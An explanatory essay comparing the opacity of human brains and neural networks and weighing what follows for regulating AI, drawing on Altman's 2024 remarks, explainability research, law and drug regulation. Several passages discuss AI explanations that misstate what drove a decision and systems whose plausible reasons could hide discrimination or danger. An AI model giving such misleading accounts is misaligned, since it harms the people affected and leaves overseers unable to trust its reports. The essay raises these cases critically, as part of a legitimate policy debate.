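# Is the human brain as opaque as an AI system, and should opacity stop AI from being regulated?

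## The comparison between brains and AI systems, and what people conclude from it

An artificial neural network is a computer program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of written instructions. Neural networks run chatbots such as ChatGPT, and banks and hospitals use others to score loan applications or read X-rays. Nobody can fully explain how a large network or a human brain arrives at a given output, yet people still hold jobs, sign contracts and answer to courts. People often compare the two when arguing about how governments should treat AI, but they disagree about what follows from the comparison.

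Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a much-reported version of the comparison at a United Nations summit on AI in Geneva on 30 May 2024. Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of *The Atlantic*, was interviewing him. Altman conceded that OpenAI had "certainly" not solved interpretability, the research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal computations. Thompson asked whether that was a reason to stop releasing new and more powerful models. Altman answered that nobody understands Thompson's brain "at a neuron-by-neuron level" either, but Thompson can follow rules and other people can ask him why he thinks something. He added that there were other ways to understand a system, and that the behaviour of OpenAI's systems was "extremely well characterized".

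The fullest record of the exchange is a machine-generated transcript, Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Sam Altman (remote) and Nick Thompson (in-person)* (2024), which carries a warning that its accuracy is not guaranteed. A press report from the following week, the Inquirer's *Sam Altman admits OpenAI doesn’t understand how AI works* (2024), gives the question and the remark about the brain in almost the same words. It omits the sentence about well-characterized behaviour, so the transcript is the only source used here for that sentence.

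Altman's remark about the brain shows that people trust one another without knowing anything about neurons, but not that a language model deserves the same trust. He cited in Thompson's favour that Thompson follows rules and can give reasons, and somebody still has to establish that a model does either reliably. Later in the interview, according to Digital Watch, Altman himself called it a mistake to assume that AI systems are "human-like in their thinking" and said that he tries to regard them as "an alien intelligence". The two positions are consistent, but the second weakens the first, because the ways people judge one another may not work on something alien. Four weeks before the interview, as Harvard Magazine's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Speaks About AI at Harvard* (2024) reports, he said that people could understand these systems "in important ways", but that he was not sure that asking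 what every artificial neuron does was the right question.

### How a network comes to follow rules that nobody wrote

Suppose that a bank uses a small network to decide on loans, and that it refuses an applicant. The network's input is a row of numbers, such as the applicant's income, debts, missed payments and years in the current job. An artificial neuron is a short calculation on such numbers. It multiplies each one by a *weight*, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the total on if it is positive, or zero if it is not. In symbols, for one common type of neuron:

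output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights and b is the constant. A neuron might have a weight of 2 on missed payments, a weight of −1 on years in the job, and a constant of zero. For an applicant with three missed payments and one year in the job, it gives 6 − 1 = 5. For an applicant with three missed payments and ten years in the job, the sum is 6 − 10 = −4, so it gives 0. Neurons are arranged in layers, each feeding the next, and the last layer produces the estimated chance that the applicant will default. The bank refuses any applicant whose estimate is above a cut-off.

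The 2 and the −1 came from training, and nobody at the bank typed them in. The weights start out random, so the first estimates are worthless. Training then runs through past loans whose outcome the bank knows. For each loan, a program compares the network's estimate with what happened, works out for every weight whether a slightly higher or lower value would have shrunk the error, and moves the weight a little in that direction. After enough repetitions, the estimates become useful. The programmers chose the data, the layout of the layers and the measure of error, and the program calculated the weights. A large language model has billions of weights and goes through the same kind of training with text, at first by predicting the next fragment of a passage. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) summarizes this as "We design the rules of training, but not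 the specific behaviors that emerge."

Anyone can understand the two-input neuron above, which offsets missed payments against job stability. But in a large network, a typical neuron connects to thousands of others, and according to OpenAI, most neurons seem to serve many distinct functions at once. In the technical paper behind OpenAI's post, Gao and colleagues describe neurons that activate in unpredictable patterns matching no concept a person would recognise. An engineer with a complete printout of the weights still could not say why the applicant was refused.

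### Opacity, and some things that resemble it

A system is opaque to a person who cannot tell how it gets from its inputs to its outputs, so the same network may be opaque to a credit applicant and clear to the bank. *Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025), a philosopher's account that also starts from a rejected credit application, treats opacity as a relation between a person and a system and distinguishes three kinds. Under "shallow" opacity, the bank could find out the reasons for the decision but tells the applicant only that the system has decided. Under "standard" or black-box opacity, the bank's own analysts do not know the reasons. Under "deep" opacity, they could not find out however hard they tried.

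Shallow opacity is a form of secrecy, and disclosure removes it. Harvard Magazine points out that many academics cannot study OpenAI's model because the company keeps its code and details secret. But even if OpenAI published everything, the model's neurons would still be hard to interpret. Lack of expertise can also be overcome, since an applicant who cannot read code can find someone who can. Complexity is harder to overcome. An airliner has more parts than any one engineer can keep in mind, but engineers gave each part its function and can trace a fault to it, and Kroll (2018), in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, observes that complex aviation systems still come with robust guarantees of safety. A neural network's size makes it harder to understand, but the greater difficulty is that nobody assigned functions to its parts. The comparison with the brain concerns this kind of opacity, which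 remains even when an expert has full access and plenty of time.

Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, agree that secrecy and the need for specialised knowledge are not unique to machine learning. They argue that it is set apart by two properties that people tend to confuse. A model is *inscrutable* if people cannot understand it even when they can inspect it. It is *nonintuitive* if people can follow its rule but the rule rests on a statistical pattern they cannot judge by intuition. Suppose the bank's analysts managed to extract the rule behind the refusal and found it was based on a higher default rate among people who fill in the form after midnight. The rule would be clear, but the applicant would still want to know whether it was a good reason to refuse a loan.

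### Two meanings of "why", and two ways to check

The applicant who asks "why?" may want a *causal explanation* or a *justification*. A causal explanation describes what produced the decision, for example that three missed payments pushed the estimate over the cut-off. A justification gives the reasons that make the decision right or lawful, whatever produced it. For example, missed payments are relevant to the ability to repay, and the law lets lenders count them.

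Explaining what caused a decision is different from justifying it. Kroll imagines a credit model that finds a link between the quality of borrowers' clothes and their income. The link may be strong, but nice clothes do not make anyone creditworthy, and he thinks a proper review should reject such a model. Its decisions have a complete causal explanation but no justification. A human loan officer who refuses someone out of dislike, then points to debts that would have warranted a refusal anyway, has given a respectable justification but a false causal explanation.

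Müller thinks that people who ask a bank this question want a justification, not only the causes. Zerilli says in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* that most research on explainable AI likewise aims to let people assess whether an automated decision is justified. Selbst and Barocas warn that once an explanation reveals the rule behind a decision, people usually rely on intuition to judge whether the rule is acceptable. Intuition works for obviously good or bad rules but fails for merely strange ones, which are often the patterns that make machine learning worth using. So even a complete account of the *mechanism*, the internal steps by which a brain or a network produces its behaviour, would not settle whether the bank treated the applicant properly. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether anyone can settle this without knowing the mechanism.

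There are also two ways to check the bank's network. Interpretability researchers would look inside it for the computations that connect, say, the applicant's address to the refusal. An *evaluation*, a structured test of what an AI system can do or tends to do, can be run without looking inside. Testers might run ten thousand old applications through the network, rerun them with only the address changed, and count how many decisions change. *Behaviour-based oversight* relies on this second kind of check. A regulator makes the bank run such tests before it uses the network, monitors the refusals afterwards, and fines the bank if the pattern is unlawful, all without knowing what the weights are doing. Banks supervise human loan officers in roughly this way.

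### What people conclude from the shared premise

Few informed people dispute that large networks are opaque. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, on the campaigning website If Anyone Builds It, quotes Leo Gao, the OpenAI researcher whose work on neurons is discussed above. In 2024 he called it "quite accurate" to say that "we don't understand how neural networks work". The page adds that the heads of three leading AI companies, including Altman, have acknowledged the same thing. The site accompanies a book that argues against building superhuman AI at all. Altman made the same admission but defended further releases, so the admission alone cannot settle whether AI development should continue.

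Altman concluded that a company may release opaque AI, provided it has other grounds for thinking the AI is safe. He was answering a question about release, and he did not say in that answer that governments should leave AI unregulated, although people sometimes use the comparison with the brain to argue that they should.

Others draw a conclusion about how much explanation people are owed for AI decisions that affect them. The *same-standard view* is that AI decisions should require no more explanation than human ones. In *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Müller (2021) reports the charge, made by Zerilli and colleagues, that the public may be applying a double standard when it demands explanations for machine decisions that people often cannot give for their own. The *higher-standard view* is that AI should have to be more transparent than human decision-makers. Philosophers have argued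 for both views. In the loan example, the dispute is over whether the bank owes the applicant a fuller explanation when a network refused her than when an officer did.

A third conclusion is that governments can regulate opaque AI much as they regulate people. Kroll writes that understanding the precise mechanism may often be unnecessary, "just as we do not understand how humans make decisions", as long as someone has established how the system interacts with the world. But he wants the makers of a system to document their assumptions and test it against its purpose, and he calls the use of an inadequate system malpractice by whoever controls it. He also goes further than most in claiming that the mechanisms of software "can always be examined and explained". He was writing in 2018, and his examples included credit scoring and online advertising. His claim about software is hard to reconcile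 with what OpenAI said about its own models in 2025, but his case for judging systems by their purposes, inputs and outcomes doesn't depend on it.

Someone could accept one of these conclusions without accepting the others. For example, they could hold that the bank owes the refused applicant only the short statement of reasons an officer would give her, and also that the bank should have tested the network for a year before using it. They could also accept the premise and reject all three conclusions, arguing that a person's good conduct is evidence about that person in a way that a model's is not.

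### Three ways in which opacity might "block" regulation

The claim that opacity stands in the way of regulating AI runs together several different worries.

One conclusion people draw is that legislators cannot write rules for something they do not understand. PoliticsHome's *AI may soon outsmart humans* opens by saying that legislators need "a basic understanding of how current AI works" to regulate it effectively. The article sets out to provide that understanding in a four-minute read, so it can hardly mean knowledge of individual weights. A parliament can ban lenders from rejecting people because of their religion without knowing how any lender, human or AI, reaches a decision.

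A more serious worry is that nobody could check whether a system obeys the rules. PYMNTS's *Google Predicts AI Will Be An Issue For Regulators* covered remarks made in December 2017 by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who then worked at Google. The article explained that because networks learn on their own, their developers cannot tell regulators exactly how they work. How much this matters depends on how the rule is worded. An inspector who cannot read a network's mechanism cannot directly confirm that it follows a rule about that mechanism, such as "The network must not use religion." She can, however, use matched applications to test a rule about behaviour, such as "Applicants who differ only in religion must get the same answer." But the test covers only the applications she thought to try, and with a chatbot that accepts any text, she can try only a tiny fraction of what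 users will type.

The remaining worry is that opaque systems should not be allowed at all where much is at stake. Kroll describes and rejects this position, whose proponents think inscrutability is insurmountable and see no other answer than keeping opaque systems out of important decisions. Harvard Magazine attributes a milder view to some academics, who think we should understand AI models before making them autonomous or using them in fields such as healthcare. Since a ban is a strict form of regulation, opacity would be a reason to regulate rather than something that blocks regulation. Thompson's question in Geneva raised this worry, and Altman's reply, if it succeeds, addresses only this worry. It doesn't explain how an inspector would check a rule.

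Which of these positions is right depends partly on values, such as how much risk is worth running for how much benefit. It also depends on four questions of fact:

- How much can neuroscience explain about a brain, and how much can interpretability explain about a network? If one is much easier to open than the other, then "equally opaque" is false, and the same-standard view loses some of its appeal or gains some.
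- When people or AI systems say why they did something, is the answer true? Altman's remark that others can ask Thompson for his reasons has force only if such answers are worth having.
- Does good behaviour under test predict good behaviour in use? Behaviour-based oversight stands or falls with this, and so does the claim that a model's behaviour is well characterized.
- What do existing laws already demand of decision-makers whom nobody fully understands, whether they are loan officers or networks?

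## Whether AI should have to explain itself more than people do

Under the same-standard view, an applicant refused a loan by a bank's neural network would get the sort of explanation a loan officer would have given her, and no more. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018) made a widely cited case for this view. The four researchers worked in philosophy, computer science and law at the University of Otago in New Zealand. They supported a legal right to an explanation, but rejected the assumption that a proper explanation of an AI decision has to expose the system's inner workings.

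Zerilli and colleagues found that assumption in a 2018 report by a committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British parliament. The committee thought it unacceptable to deploy an AI system that substantially affects someone's life unless the system could give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions, even if this delayed some uses of neural networks. In law, medicine and finance, it wanted regulators to have the power to require more transparent systems, even if those systems were somewhat less accurate. Zerilli and colleagues answered that the people who now make such decisions cannot meet that standard either.

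Their paper does not number its steps. Put in order, the argument runs:

1. Human decision-makers cannot show how they reached their decisions. They give reasons, and the mechanism behind the reasons stays hidden.
2. Reasons of that kind are enough to justify a decision to the people it affects.
3. An AI system can supply explanations of the same kind, about as good as the human ones.
4. How much explanation a decision calls for depends on what is at stake, not on who or what makes it.
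5. So AI systems should have to explain their decisions in the way people do, and no further.

Critics have attacked each of the first four steps.

### Do people show how they decide?

Loan officers, parole boards and judges rely on first impressions and hunches. Zerilli and colleagues quote a researcher who thinks a well-dressed young applicant has a better chance with a human credit checker than an unshaven one. They also cite a 2018 review by McEwen, Eldridge and Caruso, which concluded that hostile press coverage affects judges and jurors to a similar degree, however hard they try to be impartial. A judge may decide what outcome is fair and look for a precedent afterwards. Appeal courts rarely overturn a trial judge's opinion of a witness's honesty, because only the trial judge saw the witness. When a judge says how much weight she gave each factor in sentencing, nobody knows how her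 brain arrived at those weights.

One objection is that public decision-makers rarely work alone. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, attributes it to the philosopher Jocelyn Maclure, who argues that judicial norms and social checks may make up for the limits of individual minds, while algorithms have no such institutions around them. Zerilli and colleagues concede that committee members have to justify their views to one another, but doubt that this makes the justifications good. They cite a 1978 study in which people more readily let a stranger jump the queue for a photocopier if the stranger added "because I have to make copies", though they admit that a photocopier queue is not a public inquiry. Their better reply is that the objection compares one machine with a group of people, and a group is also more transparent than a single person. A court or bank could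 place a model's decisions under the same committees and appeals. Maclure's point is a reason to do that, but it does not by itself show that the model's decisions need a fuller explanation.

Few people complain that human decisions are opaque, perhaps because, as Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022) suspected in *The Human Black-Box*, they overrate how well they understand one another's decisions. The researchers first confirmed that people demand more explanation from algorithms than from humans. In three online experiments with about 200 participants each, described in the paper's supplement, people read about a prison sentence, a job screening or a medical scan and rated from 1 to 7 how far the decision-maker should have to explain the decision. Ratings were higher for algorithms than for humans in all three cases: 5.79 against 5.17 for the sentence, 5.66 against 4.73 for the job, and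 5.77 against 5.43 for the scan. The human ratings were all above the midpoint of 4, so participants also wanted explanations from judges, recruiters and radiologists, though somewhat less strongly.

The main experiments used about 400 people for each of three decisions. Each participant read about either a human or an algorithm. Half of them rated straight away how well they understood the decision-making process. The other half first had to write out in detail how the process works, an exercise that tends to show people how little they know, and gave their rating afterwards. The average ratings, from 1 ("do not understand at all") to 7 ("completely understand"), were:

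| Decision | Human, rated at once | Algorithm, rated at once | Human, rated after explaining | Algorithm, rated after explaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging a defendant's risk of reoffending | 5.35 | 3.96 | 3.22 | 3.03 |
| Screening video interviews | 5.92 | 4.15 | 3.74 | 2.94 |
| Reading MRI scans | 4.69 | 3.17 | 2.94 | 2.61 |

Participants who rated their understanding immediately thought they understood the judge far better than the algorithm, with a gap of 1.39 points. The gap was 0.19 points among those who first tried to explain the process. It also nearly closed for the radiologist, but a gap of 0.80 points remained for the recruiter.

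Bonezzi and colleagues think people imagine how they would decide themselves and assume another human does much the same. To test this, they told some participants that ordinary people find it easy to judge a defendant's risk, and told others that ordinary people are very bad at it. In the first group, confidence about the judge fell by 1.38 points after participants tried to explain the process, while confidence about the algorithm fell by 0.72. In the second group, it fell by 0.48 for the judge and 0.91 for the algorithm, a difference that could be due to chance. In another experiment, participants who first wrote about how they differ from a radiologist no longer showed the extra overconfidence about radiologists. In *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge also found, in experiments with 2,699 participants, that people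 overestimate how well they understand human medical decisions.

So people's tolerance of opaque judges rests partly on an illusion. This doesn't show that judges are as opaque as algorithms, which Bonezzi and colleagues assumed rather than measured. People can overestimate how well they understand judges and still understand them better than they understand a neural network. The participants also knew nothing about how either decision-maker worked, and the researchers say that giving people this information might shrink the illusion or make it worse.

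Bonezzi and colleagues add that holding algorithms to a higher standard of transparency than people may harm society when the algorithms are also more accurate. In *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable*, a commentary for the British Psychological Society, Young (2022) argues that a judge's long and competitive career gives people some reason to trust her without an explanation. An algorithm would need its own track record to be trusted in the same way.

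### Are reasons enough?

For the second step, Zerilli and colleagues borrow from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described three ways of explaining what something does. We can describe its physics, describe its design (how its parts work together), or treat it as something with beliefs and desires and ask what it would sensibly do. Dennett called the third way taking the *intentional stance*. If Mary stays at home on a Saturday night, her friends will be satisfied to hear that she overspent last week and is saving for a house. A list of her brain states would be more complete but of no use to them. Judges also explain their decisions through beliefs and desires, though their beliefs are more numerous and more formal. Zerilli and colleagues know of no case in which anyone required a human decision-maker to give a design-level explanation, and they see no reason to treat such explanations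 as the ideal for machines.

Most legal systems require public bodies to explain their decisions, which in Europe means stating the legal basis (Slosser, 2022). In law, the *universal inscrutability argument* is that an AI decision needs no explanation beyond what the law already requires of officials, because nobody knows in mechanistic detail how either a brain or a network reaches a legal decision.

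Sarid and Ben-Zvi (2023), in *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State*, think this argument is about the wrong kind of opacity. An account of an official's brain chemistry would not justify her decision, so it hardly matters that nobody can give one. Administrative law concerns *motivating reasons*, the considerations that count in favour of a decision and that the official actually took into account. People routinely ask officials for these reasons and scrutinise the answers, so officials are not black boxes in the sense that matters to the law. Sarid and Ben-Zvi also hold that giving people adequate reasons is part of respecting them as agents, and that an agency compromises this ideal when it relies on predictions nobody can explain.

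In *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability*, Slosser and Olsen (2025) defend the universal inscrutability argument. They agree about the brain chemistry, but they place motivation inside "the black box of the human mind" and point out that an official's motives may have nothing to do with the legal justification for her decision. An official who has to explain a decision reconstructs the institution's reasons and leaves out her own. Slosser and Olsen care about the quality of those reasons, which they would assess with something like a Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine's answers from a person's. If a system can justify its decisions as well as officials do, they see no legal objection to its lack of motives.

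This is convincing where the rules settle the answer. If a planning office refuses a permit because the plot lies in a flood zone, the official's private motives don't affect whether the refusal is right. The argument is less convincing where an official could lawfully have said yes or no, because that official may act like the loan officer who refuses out of dislike and then cites real debts. The applicant's complaint is that someone the officer liked better would have got a yes, and the officer's letter will not show that. Slosser and Olsen want institutions robust enough to guard against explanations that are persuasive and false. A test that examines only the text cannot do that, so they need another check on the decision-maker, whether it is a person or a machine.

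Reasons are also little help when a machine breaks down. If an automated car drives into a barrier because its software misreads low sunlight, saying that the car mistook the barrier for open road would be true in a way. But an engineer who has to repair the car, or decide whether others of its type can keep driving, needs a design-level explanation.

Someone who favours the same standard for people and AI can reply that we treat people similarly. When a driver has a seizure at the wheel, a neurologist looks for the cause, and nobody asks for her reasons. I think this reply only partly succeeds, because a seizure looks nothing like a decision to turn left. A faulty network may produce outputs in the same format as a working one, with equally fluent reasons, so people who see only the reasons may never realise that they should call an engineer.

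### Can a machine give reasons of the same kind?

People who receive a decision mostly want to know which factors counted and how much. Zerilli and colleagues think AI systems can provide this information, and give the example of a driver who missed the cheapest tier of car insurance. The insurer could list the factors that raised or lowered her estimated risk, with pluses and minuses to show their strength. It could tell her what share of drivers like her qualified, or describe a similar customer who later had an accident. Or it could tell her what would have changed the outcome, such as doing no more than 10% of her driving at night. Zerilli and colleagues consider the list of factors and the statement of what would have changed the outcome especially close to human reasons. They say the list has the rudimentary structure of a judge's sentencing remarks.

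Such explanations often come from a second program, and Peters describes a prominent one called LIME. It takes a single decision, alters the inputs slightly, records how the network's output changes, and fits a simple weighted sum that imitates the network for similar cases. The factors with the largest weights become the explanation. For a patient whom a network has diagnosed with flu, LIME might list sneezing, headache and no fatigue.

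But the network did not use that weighted sum, so the explanation can be wrong. In Peters's example, a network predicts which prisoners will reoffend, and criminal history, age and ethnicity are all correlated in the records it learned from. The explanation program reports that a prisoner's age drove the prediction when the network relied on ethnicity. Because age and ethnicity are correlated, the explanation will often predict the network's output correctly while misleading the prisoner about what he would most want to know.

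Those who would hold AI and people to the same standard can answer that people misreport their reasons too. In his later paper on machine learning decisions, Zerilli proposed that AI explanations should predict a system's outputs at least as well as people's reasons predict their decisions, and he saw no grounds for thinking they would do worse.

Peters thinks people will often act on the reasons they give, because stating a reason changes what they do next. Suppose a recruiter says she rejected a candidate for lack of experience. Even if that was not the real cause, her colleagues will call her inconsistent if she hires someone equally inexperienced the next day, so she tends to make experience count from then on. Philosophers call this *mindshaping*. Peters cites follow-up experiments in which people who had unwittingly defended a choice they never made stuck to it later. A program that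 explains a network's decisions has no such influence on the network. If it wrongly cites age, it will keep doing so until a programmer notices. Giving it that influence would force the network to follow the simpler explanation and lose the accuracy people chose it for.

He also concludes that the proposal of Zerilli and colleagues would encourage people to trust machines without good grounds. People trust someone who gives reasons partly because they expect that person to stick to those reasons, and they may extend the same trust to a machine that gives reasons in the human style.

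Peters claims only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent, and he allows that weakness of will can stop people from acting on their stated reasons. His argument still has gaps. Self-regulation helps the next candidate, but the one whom the recruiter has already rejected still has a false explanation. Peters also notes that people are seldom accused of inconsistency and infers that they mostly live up to their stated reasons, but accusations would be just as rare if nobody checked. And he was writing about separate explanation programs. A language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers uses that text as input, so the text could in principle influence the answer.

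### Does it matter who or what decides?

Defenders of the fourth step can still support strict rules. For sensitive work such as medical screening and parole, Zerilli and colleagues want a strong system of audits, with certification beforehand and periodic independent reviews of the decision-maker's performance afterward. For web search or film recommendations, certification alone might be enough. In both cases, they would apply the same requirements to people and machines.

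Zerilli and colleagues consider two reasons for treating machines more strictly. The first is that one algorithm may make decisions affecting millions of people. They answer that a supreme court may do the same, and that the higher stakes justify more transparency in both cases. The second is that algorithms cannot lose their jobs or go to prison. They reply that people need such threats only because their motives can lead them astray, so the threats merely bring people up to the level of machines. That is plausible for a program that scores loan applications, but it assumes that a machine has nothing like a motive that could lead it astray, which people who worry about more capable systems dispute.

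They did accept one exception. If AI became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people, a stricter standard for AI would probably be justified, since there would be little point in adopting it otherwise. They did not extend this exception to explanations, because nobody they had read claimed algorithms could be more transparent than people.

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill breaks the argument into two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and the second is that, if so, nobody has good grounds for demanding more transparency from it. Hill disputes only the second. Even if people and machines reveal equally much, he argues, they may differ in what they leave hidden. A person's hidden reasoning won't lead to a decision to turn the universe into paper clips, but some theorists fear that an AI system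 could carry out an instruction in a way that disastrous. If they are right, the system's ability to give plausible reasons makes matters worse, because those reasons would disguise the danger.

Hill's second example is closer to how AI is used now. People discriminate in familiar ways, but a network may find new ways to discriminate and to hide it. Zerilli and colleagues had argued that machine bias is not unique and that compulsory software updates could deal with some of it, much as compulsory training does for doctors. Hill thinks this addresses the worry that machines will copy human prejudices, but not the worry that they will develop new ones.

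He would judge hidden processes by how stable, uniform and safe they are. He argues that human ones evolved slowly and are much the same in everyone, while AI systems change fast and differ in their data and goals. He would apply the same test to people, and says nobody should entrust decisions to new kinds of humans if they were as varied and changeable as AI. His position is consistent, but it depends on facts for which he gives no measurements. Zerilli and colleagues mention the "noisiness" of individual human reasoners as a reason public bodies use committees, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that human judgment is uniform. And if stability and safety are what count, extensive testing might establish them without any explanation.

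In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) gives a political reason for caring who decides. He uses "legitimacy" in the sociologist's sense, to mean a widespread belief among people subject to a power that those who exercise it do so rightfully. People form that belief partly from reasons they can follow. If they cannot tell why a system acted, even its correct decisions look arbitrary, so he calls opacity a "legitimacy defect". Accuracy does not fix this defect. A company's internal procedures do not fix it either, however polished they are, because the company's power does not come from the people it governs.

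Abiri's remedies are closer to the same-standard view than his diagnosis suggests. Where explaining individual decisions is not feasible, he would accept published principles for the whole system, short plain-language letters for serious decisions, and a way to have decisions reviewed. His disagreement with the fourth step is mainly about authority. A model from a private supplier lacks the publicly recognised office that gives a judge authority, so its authority has to come from somewhere else.

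Making belief the goal creates a problem. Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak found in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency* that people feel they understand an algorithm better when they merely believe an explanation is available, even if they never read it, and that this can lead them to rely on the algorithm without good reason. A government that wanted only acceptance could get some of it by offering an explanation that nobody reads. Abiri's second look offers some protection against this, provided the reviewer can change the result.

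### Two refusals of bail

Suppose a judge refuses bail to a man charged with burglary. She explains in one paragraph that he missed a court date last year, he has no fixed address, and the evidence against him is strong. In the next county, a model makes these decisions. It gives a man with the same record a risk score of 8 out of 10, above the cut-off of 7. An explanation program lists the missed court date as the largest factor, followed by the lack of an address and his age, and calculates that he would have scored 6 with a fixed address.

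Both men can use the reasons they were given. If the first missed his court date because he was in hospital, his lawyer can raise that on appeal. The second can raise it too, as long as somebody reviews the model's decisions. Neither a scan of the judge's brain nor a printout of the model's weights would help them. The same-standard view therefore looks right about the form an explanation should take.

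Either explanation may be untrue. The judge may have been influenced by dislike of the man's manner in court, and the model may have relied on ethnicity while the explanation program cited age. Peters would expect the judge, having written that a missed court date is serious, to treat it as serious next time, but would not expect the model to correct itself in this way. Slosser and Olsen would ask whether the stated grounds legally justify the refusal, and those grounds might do so in both counties. Sarid and Ben-Zvi would want to know which grounds actually influenced the decision, which neither document is guaranteed to show.

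But an auditor can test the model in a way that nobody can test the judge. As with the bank's loan applications, the auditor can rerun the first man's file, and many others, with only the ethnicity changed. Nobody can have the same judge hear his case again on the same morning with only his ethnicity changed. The test is imperfect, since a model could infer ethnicity from an address or a school, but it takes little effort and does not make the model less accurate. Zerilli and colleagues object to standards that machines cannot meet or can meet only by performing worse, and their objection does not apply to this test. A county could reasonably demand such tests of its model and nothing comparable of its judges, because more evidence is available about the model. That justifies a higher standard of testing without assuming that the model is more opaque than the judge.

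The second man might also ask who chose 7 as the cut-off. If the legislature chose it, his position is roughly the same as the first man's. If the supplier chose it, he has the complaint that Abiri describes, and even a perfect explanation of his score would not resolve it.

Part of this dispute is about what people owe one another, which no experiment will settle, but researchers can test the third step. In 2022 Peters knew of no study that had compared how well human and AI explanations predict later decisions. Researchers could give volunteers the reasons from a hundred of the judge's bail rulings, ask them to predict her next hundred, and then do the same with the model's explanations. To test Hill's claim, they would need to compare how much rulings on matching defendants vary, both between judges and from the same judge a year later, with how much the model's answers change when its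 supplier retrains it on new records.

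## The case for regulating opaque systems by what they do

Supporters of behaviour-based oversight think a government can decide whether a bank may use a neural network, and on what conditions, without knowing how the network works, because governments already regulate medicines and people without fully knowing how they work. Herrera and Calderón (2025), in *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw*, compare AI with vaccines, which citizens trust without understanding the biochemistry. They think audits, certification and ethics review boards could support the same kind of trust in AI. But the comparison covers only the public's ignorance. Biochemists understand a good deal about vaccines, so a drug that its own makers could not explain would be a closer precedent.

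### Medicines

To sell a new drug in the United States, a company has to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and that it works. Since 1962, the law has required "substantial evidence" of effectiveness from well-controlled studies. In a typical trial, researchers assign patients at random to the new drug or a placebo, conceal who got which, and count how many in each group recover. Because chance alone decides who gets the drug, the groups should be alike on average in everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. If recovery is much more common in the drug group, the drug is the likely cause. Researchers can draw that conclusion without knowing how the drug works, so the FDA can approve a drug whose mechanism is unknown. In that case, FDA rules require the company to say on the label that the mechanism is unknown.

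Regulators still use what they know about mechanisms. Drug companies submit laboratory and animal studies, which can suggest which side effects to look for in people. But regulators can approve a drug even when those studies don't show how it works.

Regulators can approve a drug without knowing how it works. The FDA approved lithium for mania in 1970, and researchers are still unsure how it steadies mood. Aspirin shows that doctors, too, can make good use of a drug they don't understand. Bayer began selling it in 1899, and in 1971 the pharmacologist John Vane reported that it blocks the body's production of prostaglandins, substances involved in pain and inflammation. Aspirin is a weaker precedent for regulation, though, because it went on sale long before anyone had to prove that a drug worked.

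Trials miss rare harms. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, and the company tests it on 3,000 people. The chance that none of them suffers liver failure is about 74% (0.9999^3,000). If a million people then take the drug, about 100 of them will suffer liver failure. Companies therefore have to report harms after approval, and regulators can demand further studies, add warnings or take a drug off the market. Millions of people took the painkiller Vioxx between 1999 and 2004, when Merck stopped selling it after a longer trial found more heart attacks and strokes among patients taking it.

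### London's argument for accuracy over explanation

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, applies this reasoning to AI systems that diagnose patients or predict how they will fare. He rejects some critics' view that doctors should not rely on such a system unless it can justify its advice as a human expert would. He argues that this standard suits experts such as structural engineers, who can explain why a bridge will stand because they know nearly all the causes that matter. Doctors, by contrast, often learn that a treatment works long before they learn why, and their theories about the causes are often wrong. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, despite the theories that led researchers to try them.

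Trusting a theory can also harm people. Surgeons long favoured radical mastectomy over less drastic operations for breast cancer because they believed removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. Any surgeon could have explained this theory to a patient, but clinical trials eventually showed it was false.

London also considers two meanings of "interpretable". Doctors and AI systems both make interpretable decisions if it is enough that someone can give a sensible account of the decision afterwards. Neither does if a person must be able to work through every step that led to the decision, since an experienced doctor relies on associations that she cannot fully put into words. He sees no reason to prefer a less accurate system under either meaning, and he has called a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice".

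The most awkward case for London is a network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It rated people with asthma as safer than average. In the hospital records they did die less often, because doctors sent them straight to intensive care, but a hospital that used the scores to decide whom to send home would have put them in danger. The researchers preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct. London answers that the network had correctly predicted the risk of death under usual care, and that deciding who needs care is a different task. He wants regulators to approve each system for specific tasks, as they approve drugs for specific conditions, after trials that compare it with current practice. Hospitals would then keep checking its accuracy.

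These rules would have prevented the network from being used for a task it could not do. But they work only if somebody notices that the task has changed, and London underrates how much a readable model helps with this. A doctor who reads "asthma lowers the risk" will object before the hospital sends anyone home, whereas a trial might reveal the same mistake through deaths.

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, object that clinicians may prefer systems they can interpret, and that this alone gives designers a reason to build them. An accurate system helps nobody if doctors ignore it. London could answer that this preference may be a mistake, having observed in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* that professionals routinely overrate their own judgement and underrate statistical methods. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of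 Medical AI* argues for explanations on different grounds: even approximate ones can make doctors more accurate when they work with an AI system. A trial could settle this by giving some doctors the system's advice with an explanation and others the advice alone. London's approach therefore leaves room for explanations, provided that they improve results.

The doctor's remaining role also matters. Blackman reviews the arguments on both sides and finds a compelling case against black-box systems that act autonomously, but not against every medical AI system that lacks an explanation.

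### Licences, records and courts

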